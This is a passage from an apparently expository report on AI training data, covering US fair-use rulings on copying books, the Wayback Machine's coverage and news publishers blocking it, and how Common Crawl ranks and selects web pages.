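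ROSS's engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. ROSS lost even though the public never saw a copied headnote, so a developer cannot rely only on keeping copied works out of sight. The purpose of the copying and the market it enters also matter.

| Case | Who copied | What users received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust, 2014 | University libraries | Page numbers and word counts | Fair use |
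| Google Books, 2015 | Google | Snippets | Fair use |
| Hachette, 2024 | Internet Archive | Whole books | Not fair use |
| Bartz, 2025 | Anthropic | Text written by a model | Training fair; keeping pirated books not |
| Kadrey, 2025 | Meta | Text written by a model | Fair use on the evidence presented |
| ROSS, 2026 | ROSS Intelligence | Passages from court opinions | Not fair use |

Lawyers disagree about how far the ROSS ruling extends. The court stressed that the engine was not generative AI, which writes new text. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, nevertheless expects trouble for generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision on fair use and on merger, the rule that copyright does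 not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language.

### What publishers and libraries argue

Publishers argue that unpaid copying takes income from authors, who will then write less. In the *Hachette* case, the novelist Sandra Cisneros compared finding her books on the Archive's site to seeing her stolen possessions in a pawn shop. Publishers also say libraries have a lawful alternative, because more than 93% of American public libraries already lend licensed e-books.

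Libraries answer that these licences are worse than owning a book. A library can lend a printed book until it falls apart, but HarperCollins's e-book licence for public libraries runs out after 26 loans and Hachette's after two years. Some publishers also charge libraries more than the retail price. The Archive had tried to buy permanent e-books from the publishers, but they refused. When a licence expires, the library also has no copy left to preserve, which is the problem deposit laws were meant to prevent.

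The Second Circuit accepted that licence fees may burden libraries but held that a failed negotiation does not give anyone the right to copy. The libraries' complaint is reasonable, but it is an argument for a new statute, and judges could do little about it under the existing one. Norway's Bookshelf agreement solved a similar problem through extended collective licensing, which American law does not provide for books.

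Several library groups and 218 librarians supported the Archive in court, but the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and HathiTrust filed briefs in support of neither party. They may have feared that a broad ruling against the Archive would weaken the 2014 decision on search.

### Which rulings would reach a non-profit dataset?

If a non-profit built a corpus of books for AI research in the United States without asking permission, its legal risk would depend on where it got the books and who could obtain the text.

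If it bought the books or borrowed them from libraries and scanned them, the *Google* and *HathiTrust* rulings and Alsup's decision would support it. If it downloaded them from a pirate site, Alsup's reasoning would count against it whatever its motives, because he objected to how Anthropic had built its library. Chhabria's view is more lenient, but both are trial judges, whose decisions don't bind other courts.

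The safest course for a public AI data repository would be to keep the text on its own servers and let researchers run programs there, taking away only results such as word counts. HathiTrust won on similar facts, and the Second Circuit relied on that decision in 2024 when it explained why the Archive had lost. Letting researchers train models there is less certain. No appeals court has yet ruled on training a generative model, and a model that repeats passages would give the public parts of the text itself.

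Publishing the corpus for anyone to download would be much riskier. A file that contains a whole novel can be read like an e-book, even if, as the non-profit could argue, developers process such files and hardly anyone reads them. In *Hachette*, the judges considered what the Archive made available to the public, and they ruled against it even though its lending was free and non-commercial. The waiver of fixed damages for library copying would also not cover distribution.

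Sharing the text only with approved developers falls between these two cases. Google gave the libraries digital copies of the books they had lent it, under contracts requiring lawful use, and the court did not hold Google responsible for what the libraries might do with the copies. But those libraries already owned the books, and most AI developers would not.

The biggest uncertainty is whether publishers are entitled to a market for training data. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) explains that Bibas, in the trial ruling against ROSS, counted harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI systems. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences. The Second Circuit considers lost licensing income only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, so each new deal between a publisher and an AI company strengthens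 the publishers' position. Publishers would have a stronger claim of lost income against a shared dataset than against a single developer's private copy, because the dataset could replace licences that many developers would otherwise buy.

ROSS would mainly affect a non-profit that copied material a competitor had prepared for the same use, such as another organisation's labelled questions or summaries. A collection of laws and court opinions would be much safer. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that UpCodes, an online database of building codes, had probably made fair use of copyrighted standards that governments had adopted as law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result to the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market.

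None of these decisions settles whether a non-profit may copy ordinary web pages and show them to the public, as the Archive does in its Wayback Machine. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home, partly because broadcasters had invited them to watch for free. The Second Circuit found no such invitation from book publishers. The owner of a free website invites people to read it, so the Archive has a better argument for web pages than it had for books. The argument is weaker for news sites that charge readers or earn money from advertising, and some news publishers have blocked the Archive's crawler.

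## What the Wayback Machine holds and which publishers block it

The Internet Archive has been collecting web pages since 1996, and its Wayback Machine is the largest public web archive. Journalists and historians often find the only surviving copy of a page there. The collection has always been uneven. Since 2025, more news publishers have tried to block the Archive because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it.

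### How the collection is assembled

In its early years, the Archive got its web pages from the company Alexa, whose crawler discovered new sites by following links from sites it already knew (Thelwall and Vaughan, *A Fair History of the Web?*, 2004). The Archive also took seed URLs from DMOZ, a web directory that volunteers edited (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, 2012).

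Pages now reach the Wayback Machine by several routes. The Archive runs its own crawls, mostly with Heritrix, and imports pages that Common Crawl has collected. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) also lists feeds of new links from Wikipedia and from MediaCloud and GDELT, two projects that monitor the news. The Archive recently joined IndexNow, a system through which websites announce new or changed pages. Anyone can add a page by entering its address in Save Page Now. Libraries and other institutions that subscribe to the Archive's Archive-It service choose sites for their own collections, and many of those pages also appear in the Wayback Machine.

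Each route into the Wayback Machine has its own crawl policy, so no single policy governs what it holds. One page may be there because a Wikipedia editor cited it, and another because an employee saved it the day before a company closed. A researcher can tell that a British site ought to be in the UK Web Archive, but nobody can tell whether a given page ought to be in the Wayback Machine. A page may be missing because the Internet Archive never learned that it existed, the site blocked the crawler, or the owner asked for its removal.

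The mixture also makes the collection hard to use as a sample of the web. If a historian counts how many archived pages mention a subject in 2012 and in 2022, the difference may come from changes in how the Archive collected pages, such as the addition of Common Crawl's data.

### How much of the web it holds

Thelwall and Vaughan tested whether the Archive covered countries equally. They generated random domain names of up to four letters, such as www.abc.com.sg, and kept the 521 that were working commercial sites from four places. In early 2003 they found that the Archive held at least one page from 92% of the American sites, 72% of the Taiwanese, 70% of the Singaporean and 58% of the Chinese.

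Links were a better explanation for the difference than language. The Archive held 91% of sites that at least one other site linked to, compared with 46% of those with no such links. Language did not explain the difference, since the Archive covered Taiwan's Chinese-language sites about as well as Singapore's English-language sites. Differences in site age may also have played a part. The bias was unintentional, because a crawler that follows links finds well-connected sites first, and American sites had had longer to collect links.

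Ainsworth and colleagues asked more broadly how much of the web public archives had copied. Nobody has a full list of web addresses, so in late 2010 they drew 1,000 from each of four sources. They looked for copies in the Internet Archive, about ten smaller archives and among the temporary copies that search engines then kept.

| Source of the 1,000 addresses | Copy in any archive or search engine | Copy in the Internet Archive |
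|---|---|---|
| DMOZ, the volunteer directory | 90.7% | 78.3% |
| Delicious, where people saved bookmarks | 97.5% | 40.8% |
| Search engine indexes | 77.5% | 17.0% |
| Bitly, which shortens links | 35.2% | 7.0% |

The Archive's coverage therefore ranged from 7% to 78%, depending on where the researchers got their addresses. The DMOZ figure is high partly because the Archive used DMOZ as a source of seeds. The researchers suspected that the Bitly figure was low because many of those addresses led to private or temporary pages that no crawler would find. The first column overstates long-term preservation, because search engines kept only one copy of a page, and Google and Bing discarded theirs within about a month. The Archive's figures may be too low for new pages, because at the time it took six months to two years, possibly longer, to display what it had crawled. This could affect the Delicious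 sample, which consisted of recently added bookmarks.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, reported that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. The share was about a quarter for all pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) gives the example of a Pakistani school in Tehran that moved its website to a new domain. The old site's contents disappeared within about two years of the author leaving the school.

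Pew gave the Archive the 5.4 million addresses behind its study, apart from the posts on Twitter, and the Archive looked them up in the Wayback Machine. It held 72% of them:

| Status of the page | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| Still online, with a copy in the Wayback Machine | 56% |
| Still online, with no copy | 18% |
| Gone, with a copy | 16% |
| Gone, with no copy | about 10% |

Old pages fared worse than recent ones. Of the general web pages from 2013, about 15% had gone offline but were saved in the Wayback Machine, and roughly 23% were offline with no copy there. The Archive's staff did not check smaller archives, which may hold a few of the missing pages. They also counted a page as online if its server reported success, but some servers report success while showing an error message, so the real losses may be greater.

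The sample also overstates the Archive's coverage, as the Archive's staff point out. Pew drew its general web pages from Common Crawl, and the Archive has imported Common Crawl's data from recent years. As a result, the Wayback Machine had copies of almost every dead page from the last three years of the sample.

Two other samples in the Archive's study have the same problem to a greater degree. The staff collected about 88,000 links from 2013 *New York Times* articles and found that 40% of the linked pages were dead, but that the Wayback Machine had copies of 96% of all the linked pages. However, they took the links from articles already in the Wayback Machine, and the Archive is more likely to have saved pages that archived articles link to. The other sample came from a study at Old Dominion University, in which researchers drew 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's own index.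 About 65% of those pages were dead, and the Wayback Machine had a copy of every page because the sample came from its index.

*Who and What Links to the Internet Archive* (2013) found that only 12% of six million requests to the Wayback Machine returned a "not found" error. People mostly look for pages that somebody has linked to or remembered, and crawlers find these most easily. About three-quarters of the pages that human visitors requested and the Archive lacked had also disappeared from the live web.

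A low figure may be more relevant for AI datasets. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) looked up a million image addresses from CommonPool, a dataset for training image models, and found an Archive date for only 22.7%. Like LAION's, the dataset consists of links rather than pictures, so a researcher who wanted to rebuild it after the links had broken could not count on the Wayback Machine for the missing images.

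*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) avoids outside samples by estimating coverage from the overlap between successive crawls of the same part of the web. In the simplest case, each crawl picks pages at random from a fixed set. If each crawl reaches 46% of the set, about 46% of the pages in one crawl should turn up again in the next. The method gave roughly that figure per crawl for a collection of German academic websites. It would suit the Wayback Machine less well, because the archive's crawls favour popular pages and its many routes overlap in far from random ways.

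A copy may also be incomplete. *PixelConfig* (2026) looked for Meta's tracking code on 1,000 popular sites and 1,000 health sites, and then in the latest Wayback Machine copy of each. About 51% of the installations on the popular sites and 40% on the health sites were missing from the copies. Some sites may have added the code after the Archive's last visit, but the researchers mainly blame the way the Archive captures pages. Separate files control the code, and the Archive had saved one within a year of the check for 68% of the popular sites that used the code, but for only 18% of the health sites. A study that relied on the Wayback Machine would therefore underestimate online tracking, and would have less information about how it was set up on health sites, where it is most sensitive.

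### robots.txt and removal on request

For many years the Archive applied robots.txt retroactively. If a site's current file blocked the Archive's crawler, the Wayback Machine also hid the copies it had made before the file existed. Anyone who bought a defunct organisation's expired domain could hide its old website from the Wayback Machine by posting a two-line file, often without meaning to.

The Archive stopped following robots.txt on American government and military sites in late 2016. In April 2017 it announced that it wanted to do the same more widely, arguing that site owners write these files for search engines and rarely think of archives. Owners can still ask the Archive by email to exclude a site, and the Wayback Machine then stops showing the site's pages, including old ones.

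A site that blocks the crawler today keeps its earlier pages in the Wayback Machine, whereas exclusion by the Archive hides all of a site's archived pages from the public. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Archive has excluded the *Des Moines Register*, a daily newspaper in Iowa.

### The news publishers' blocks

Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine in 2025 because of concerns about AI. The same year, USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper owner, disallowed the Internet Archive's bots in its robots.txt files. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four bots associated with the Archive. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of those 241 sites.

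By May the count had risen to 382, including 342 local news sites. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) report that 93% of the 382 sites are American and that five of the seven largest local newspaper owners restrict the Archive: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The investment firm Alden Global Capital owns the last two.

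The January and May counts are not quite comparable. In May the reporters also searched for Heritrix, which they had left out in January, and checked sites outside the original database. Some of the 141 additional sites may therefore already have been blocking the Archive in January.

The counts also depend on which bot names the robots.txt files list. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it does not use three of the names publishers commonly disallow, including "ia_archiverbot". Yet WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites disallow that bot, a widely repeated figure that comes from the company Originality AI. Some of these publishers may have blocked nothing, although they clearly meant to. Robots.txt counts also miss publishers that use stronger methods, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation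 (EFF), a digital rights group, says the *New York Times* is one of them.

Publishers give similar reasons for their restrictions but restrict different things. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* reports that a *New York Times* spokesperson objected to the Wayback Machine giving "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. The *Financial Times* blocks all bots from its paywalled articles, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Internet Archive, so only its free articles can reach the Wayback Machine. USA Today Co. presented its changes as part of a wider effort against unauthorised scraping.

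After its access logs showed frequent visits from the Archive, the *Guardian* removed its articles from the Archive's API, the interface through which programs request data, and from the Wayback Machine's public pages. It still admits the Archive's crawler. Robert Hahn, the newspaper's head of business affairs and licensing, considered the API the obvious place for an AI company to connect its own machines. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes him calling the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is not as well structured.

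In July 2025, before the counts began, more than 60 of Alden's daily newspapers ran an editorial demanding that AI companies ask permission and pay for news content. Both of its newspaper groups are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. A publisher that wants to sell licences has a commercial reason to object to free copies, even if no AI company has yet used them, because a buyer who can get the same articles elsewhere will pay less.

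Graham replied to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that their concerns were understandable but unfounded. The Archive limits bulk downloads, works with the network company Cloudflare to monitor bots, and allows use of its collections only for scholarship and research. It was much less guarded in 2003, when it freely let researchers who could program work directly on its computers. But the terms of use restrain only people who choose to obey them, and a patient scraper could collect pages slowly enough to look like an ordinary reader. The technical limits can make large-scale copying expensive, but they probably cannot prevent it.

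More than 200 journalists signed a petition supporting the Archive. It quoted B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news and depends on archived articles from papers that have closed. Outside copies also let readers see what a publisher has changed. Publishers can archive their own work, but a third party's version is harder to tamper with (Fortune, 2026).

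Graham said in May that the Archive was talking with many publishers. On 8 June, Sandlin (2026) wrote in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* that the *New York Times*, *USA Today*, *The Atlantic* and others were still blocking the Archive.

British publishers accepted compulsory crawling in return for limits on access. The Archive has no legal right to collect against a publisher's wishes, but it could offer a similar bargain by storing articles now and showing them years later. That might satisfy a newspaper that worries about losing readers, but it would do less for one that wants to sell its back catalogue for AI training. Old articles are useful for training too, as Norway's purchase of a licence for them shows.

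### Did AI developers use the Archive?

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. There is limited evidence that developers have used the Archive.

In 2023 the *Washington Post* analysed C4, a text dataset that Google made from a Common Crawl release and that developers used to train several language models. The Wayback Machine's domain was among the 200 largest sources of text, out of about 15 million. Common Crawl's crawler had evidently visited the Archive's site as it visited any other, so developers who used C4 trained on archived pages without contacting the Archive, and perhaps without knowing it.

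The clearest case of direct copying involved out-of-copyright books rather than news. In May 2023 the Archive's website went down after machines rented from Amazon requested the text of scanned books at a rate of tens of thousands of files a second. Graham later told Nieman Lab that an AI company was responsible, and that it apologised and made a donation.

Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University and a co-author of the 2010 coverage study, has said that OpenAI uses Common Crawl and the Archive, but he did not describe how it uses the Archive. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* quotes his view that the "good guys" have become collateral damage in a fight about language models.

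The publishers' fear is plausible, but nobody has shown that the harm they describe has happened. The lack of proof is only weak evidence in the Archive's favour, because AI companies rarely disclose their training data and an article copied from the Wayback Machine reads the same as one copied from the newspaper. Web archives are usable training data, as the Spanish team showed when it trained MarIA on the national library's crawls. But developers have easier sources. Common Crawl offers its pages for bulk download, whereas the Archive tries to prevent bulk downloading, so a publisher that blocks only the Archive cuts off only one of the slower ways to collect its articles.

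Blocking the crawler mainly harms people other than the publisher. A newspaper can readmit the crawler ten years later, but the Archive cannot collect articles that have disappeared in the meantime. Local papers close often, and their websites may vanish with them.

### Who pays for the Archive

The Archive spends tens of millions of dollars a year and charges readers nothing. Its money comes from individual donations, foundations and services it sells to other institutions. Libraries, universities and governments pay for Archive-It subscriptions, and libraries also pay the Archive to scan their books. Archive-It subscribers decide part of what the Archive collects.

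With money from Press Forward, a group of foundations that supports local news, the Archive is working with the journalism organisations Poynter and Investigative Reporters and Editors to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive*. The project gives local papers a reason to cooperate with the Archive while their largest owners are blocking it.

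Federal money is a small part of the Internet Archive's budget. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled most of its existing grants as the Trump administration cut spending. The Archive lost the remainder of a grant of about $350,000, roughly 1% of its annual spending. It could absorb that loss more easily than many museums and local history projects could absorb theirs.

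The cuts may hurt the Archive more through its customers. In March 2025 the administration also moved to shrink the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the main federal funder of American libraries. A library that loses its grants may give up its Archive-It subscription, and the Archive would lose both the fee and the library staff's help in choosing sites to archive.

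## How Common Crawl chooses web pages

Common Crawl is a small American non-profit that copies about two billion web pages a month and lets anyone download them in bulk. Unlike users of the Wayback Machine, who look up single pages as they once appeared, Common Crawl's users process millions of pages by computer, and many now build language models. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation study, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer about how they decide what to collect. Baack's shorter paper from the same research, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. LAION's image links also came from Common Crawl.

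### Purpose and size

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google. He worried that Google's store of web data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted researchers and small companies to have similar data. For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly academics. Its staff deliberately leave in hate speech because someone may want to study it, and they expect users to do their own filtering. AI developers either filter the pages themselves or reuse a version that someone else has filtered. Google's C4, one of the most popular filtered versions, dropped pages containing words from a list aimed at pornography, which also removed harmless pages from LGBT communities.

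Common Crawl saves the HTML of a page, which holds its text and links, and rarely saves pictures. It also takes only some pages from each site. According to Baack, these limits are partly meant to keep the project within American fair use. They give news publishers little protection, because a single page usually contains a whole article.

Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About two-thirds of the addresses had already appeared in an earlier crawl. The 2026 crawls reported on Common Crawl's blog ranged from 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages, down from 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains in October 2025 (*October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025). The crawler's database held 25 billion known addresses in August 2023, so one crawl fetches roughly a tenth of them. Common Crawl's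 director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would mostly add junk.

Journalists and developers sometimes call the archive a copy of the internet, a description its staff reject. Behrendt (2022) asked the project's mailing list *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* and was told that nobody can calculate a percentage. Servers create many pages on request, so the number of possible pages has no limit. The main engineer, Sebastian Nagel, gave YouTube as an example of a site that the crawl barely touches. The crawl collected a few hundred thousand of YouTube's pages and none of the videos.

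Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler learns which pages rarely change and revisits them less and less often. A researcher who checks only the latest crawl will therefore underestimate how much of a site the archive holds.

### From PageRank to harmonic centrality

Common Crawl has used three methods to select pages. Differences between old and new crawls may come from the change in method, so the dates matter to anyone who combines the crawls. In 2008 Common Crawl started with its own crawler and ranked pages by PageRank, Google's original measure, which scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Each dataset took months to collect.

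In 2013 Common Crawl switched to Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, and stopped ranking pages itself. The search engine blekko donated its rankings and descriptions of 140 million sites and 22 billion pages, chosen to avoid spam and pornography. This let Common Crawl concentrate on fetching pages, and it aimed for monthly releases. The donations did not last, and later donors supplied at most 400 million addresses at a time, too few for a crawl of billions of pages, as Nagel explains in the training slides *Common Crawl* (2023).

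Since 2017, Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from other domains. It calculates the ranking from its own crawls, so it no longer depends on a search company's goodwill.

### The current method, step by step

Nagel's slides and Baack's interviews describe the process in enough detail to follow it. The budget and volume figures date from 2022 or early 2023 and may have changed since.

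1. Staff extract the links from three monthly crawls and build a graph that shows which domains link to which. The graph for June to August 2026 had 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion links.
2. They calculate each domain's harmonic centrality and rank the domains. One ranking steers the next three crawls.
3. Each domain gets a page budget that depends on its rank. The top domains could supply up to 35 million addresses per crawl. Domains below rank 64 million, and those the crawler had never seen, could supply up to 1,000.
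4. The crawler gathers candidate addresses. About 4 billion came from links in the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from sitemaps, the files in which websites list their own pages. A one-day scouting crawl, starting from 40 million home pages, found 1.5 billion more.
5. Software turns the domain scores into scores for individual pages. It raises the priority of new addresses and of those that the crawler has not visited for a while, then keeps the best until it has filled the month's quota. No fixed minimum score applies.
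6. The crawler, CCBot, checks each site's robots.txt and skips the pages it forbids. It waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, meaning one named server such as news.example.org. In 2023 a list of 4 billion addresses produced about 3 billion pages. The rest failed because of robots.txt rules, server errors, network trouble or crashes of the crawler's own machines.

Common Crawl could not copy all of a very large site even if it tried, because it pauses between requests. At one request every five seconds, it can fetch at most about 240,000 pages from a single host in two weeks.

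### Harmonic centrality

For a domain v, harmonic centrality is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

where the sum runs over every other domain u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to v adds nothing.

Suppose the web had five domains and four links, from A to B, from C to B, from D to A and from E to A.

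| Domain | Who can reach it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | A and C in one link, D and E in two | 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3 |
| A | D and E in one link | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C, D and E | Nobody | 0 |

A and B each have two direct incoming links, but B scores higher because D and E can also reach it through A. Only incoming links raise a score, so C gains nothing by linking to B, however useful its own pages are.

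Now add a sixth domain, F, run by a small community that writes in its own language. If nobody links to F, it scores 0. If B adds one link to F, every other domain can reach F through B, and F's score rises to 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓ + ⅓, or about 2.7. That one link from a well-connected domain would put F above A and give it a higher score than two links from domains that nobody links to.

The effect is much larger on the real web. If the community runs 200 sites that all link to one another but have no links from outside, each scores at most 199. If 50 million domains can reach a popular news site within three links, and the news site links to a new online shop, those domains can all reach the shop within four links, and the shop scores at least 12.5 million.

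A site with a low score can still be crawled. Under the 2022 budgets, each of the 200 sites could supply up to 1,000 addresses per crawl. That is enough for a village association with 300 pages, but it covers only 2.5% of a local newspaper's 40,000 online articles. Twelve crawls could cover 30% if each took different articles. The more serious risk for an isolated group of sites is that the crawler never finds them, because it discovers most new sites through links.

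Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes a public tool that plots the scores of the top 1,000 domains over time. The full rankings are also free to download, so the operator of a small site can look up its rank.

Nagel prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because link spammers find it harder to manipulate. Spam is still a problem for any crawler that follows links. In October 2017 CCBot collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from a network of 70,000 spam domains. Common Crawl now limits the number of subdomains it visits on each domain and looks for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains. Staff also intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck, which is the main exception to their rule against judging content.

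Nobody has shown that this ranking is right for a general sample of the web. In the 2022 discussion, Nagel said he had compared it with other public rankings and could not tell which was better. The others covered only the top million sites, far too few to guide a crawl of more than 30 million domains.

### Language and regional skew

Baack argues that the automated ranking makes sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive, and describes the majority of its content as English. Nagel's count is slightly lower, with English at 46.6% of pages in 2022, up from 44.0% in 2018. Russian had 5.9%, German 5.6% and Chinese 4.7%. Malayalam, which more than 30 million people speak in southern India, had 0.021%. Norwegian, with a small fraction of the speakers, had 0.33%, about sixteen times as much.

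Part of this gap reflects how much people publish online in each language, which no one can measure exactly. But the crawler also adds bias. It runs from a data centre in Virginia and requests English pages by preference, so a site in several languages may send it the English version. It also collects more from sites that respond quickly, and nearby servers answer faster. Fetching 100 kilobytes took 0.65 seconds from .us domains and 1.84 seconds from .cn domains.

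*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* gives a more favourable picture. It compares a random sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the sites that Chrome users visit. The languages and subjects were similar, though Common Crawl had more German and less adult content. This is reassuring for a developer who wants text like the web that Chrome users see, but it does not answer Baack's objection, because a community with few popular websites appears rarely in both samples.

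Common Crawl has started asking volunteers to suggest sites in their languages through its Web Languages project, and staff add the links to the starting points of the crawl. Under harmonic centrality, the crawler would still collect few pages from a suggested site until other sites linked to it, but it would at least find the site. Curators choose sites for the UK Web Archive in a similar way, but on a much smaller scale and with more staff time per site.

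### Do well-linked pages make better training data?

Three recent experiments suggest at best a weak relation between how well linked a page is and how much a model learns from it, which undercuts one possible justification for ranking pages by links.

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, simulated crawls on 900 million English pages from a search engine's index. Each crawler collected 20 million pages, and the team trained a small language model on each collection. They compared the models' results on 23 tests with those of a model trained on pages chosen with full knowledge of the index. A crawler that favoured pages with many incoming links reached 69.5% of that benchmark, while one that chose pages at random reached 78.1%. Their own method, Craw4LLM, reached 95.3% by scoring each page with software that developers use to filter training data, then following links from the highest-scoring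 pages.

Yu and colleagues counted links directly instead of using harmonic centrality, and their collection was a fixed snapshot. Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, tested harmonic centrality itself in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). The study used ten programs that predict how useful a page is for training to score about 3 million pages from one of Common Crawl's 2024 crawls. When only a tenth of the pages could be collected, choosing hosts by harmonic centrality gathered 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random. Choosing with perfect knowledge of each host would have gathered 4 to 8 times as many. The centrality ranking also cut the number of top-level domains, such as .fr or .org, from 422 to 223.

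Ostendorff also checked how Common Crawl actually divides its fetches among hosts. Across 5.7 million hosts, there was almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully the crawler had covered a host and the share of good pages there. Ostendorff estimates that the crawler knew the addresses of 58 million good pages it had not fetched. Many belonged to news publishers and scholarly repositories, and 23% were on .uk domains. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages resemble the fetched ones from the same host. Even if it is right, 58 million pages are only 2% or 3% of a monthly crawl.

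As a remedy, Ostendorff suggests fetching three pages from each host, scoring them, and then fetching more from the hosts that score well. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as visiting every host to the same depth. But the scoring programs are biased. One gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while another favoured English. Ostendorff warns that such a crawler could neglect languages and regions that the programs score badly. A national library with a duty to cover its country's whole web would have good reason not to use it.

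In *Hubs or Fringes?*, Badoni, Chen and Wang asked what well-linked and little-linked pages each contribute. They took text that others had filtered from Common Crawl and scored each host by its position in the link graph, using two measures other than harmonic centrality. Katz centrality counts all the chains of links leading to a host, giving less weight to longer chains. Betweenness centrality measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others. The researchers then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections of the text, each about 28 billion tokens.

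The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The central pages are those with the highest Katz scores, and the peripheral pages are those with the lowest. The mix is half central and half peripheral pages as measured by betweenness, the combination that did best.

| Skill | Random pages | Central pages | Peripheral pages | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 57.3 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
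| Comprehension | 37.9 | 35.5 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Factual knowledge | 34.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Reasoning | 19.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Language understanding | 39.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| All 23 tests | 39.8 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 41.4 |

Peripheral pages beat random ones on every skill. Central pages helped mainly with reasoning, where peripheral pages did almost as well. Badoni and colleagues suggest this is because little-linked sites hold specialised knowledge, while central sites contain more structured or procedural text. The differences are mostly one or two points, and with a smaller model the best mix gained only 0.1 points, so the explanation is still tentative. In an appendix to *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), the team acknowledges that link patterns reflect commercial incentives and the web's history, and that it did not study how its selection affects languages or regions.

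These results weaken the case for a public dataset giving small crawl budgets to sites with few inbound links. The pages that Common Crawl samples most lightly seem at least as useful for training as those it samples most heavily. Favoring the sites with few links instead would also be risky, since a mix of both kinds of pages did better than either kind alone.

### Who refuses to be crawled

A site that blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is left out of later crawls, but earlier crawls stay online. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, is the best-known study of such refusals. It audited the websites behind three AI training datasets. Lawenda compares its results with those of several other studies, which examined different sites and did not all count the same thing.

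| Sites examined | What counts as refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to the three datasets | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% |
| A random sample of domains in the same datasets | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% |
| Top news sites in ten countries, end of 2023 | A block on OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| The million most popular sites among Chrome users | A full block on OpenAI's GPTBot | 10.6% |
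| Reputable news sites that have a robots.txt file | A block on any AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites that have a robots.txt file | A block on any AI crawler | 9.1% |
| 3.4 million sites in five European countries, October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% to 3.82%, by country |

Estimates of how much of the web is closing to AI depend on which sites are counted. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a list of the world's most popular opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Popular sites tend to have many links pointing to them, so Common Crawl's ranking gives its largest crawl budgets to domains that are especially likely to opt out.

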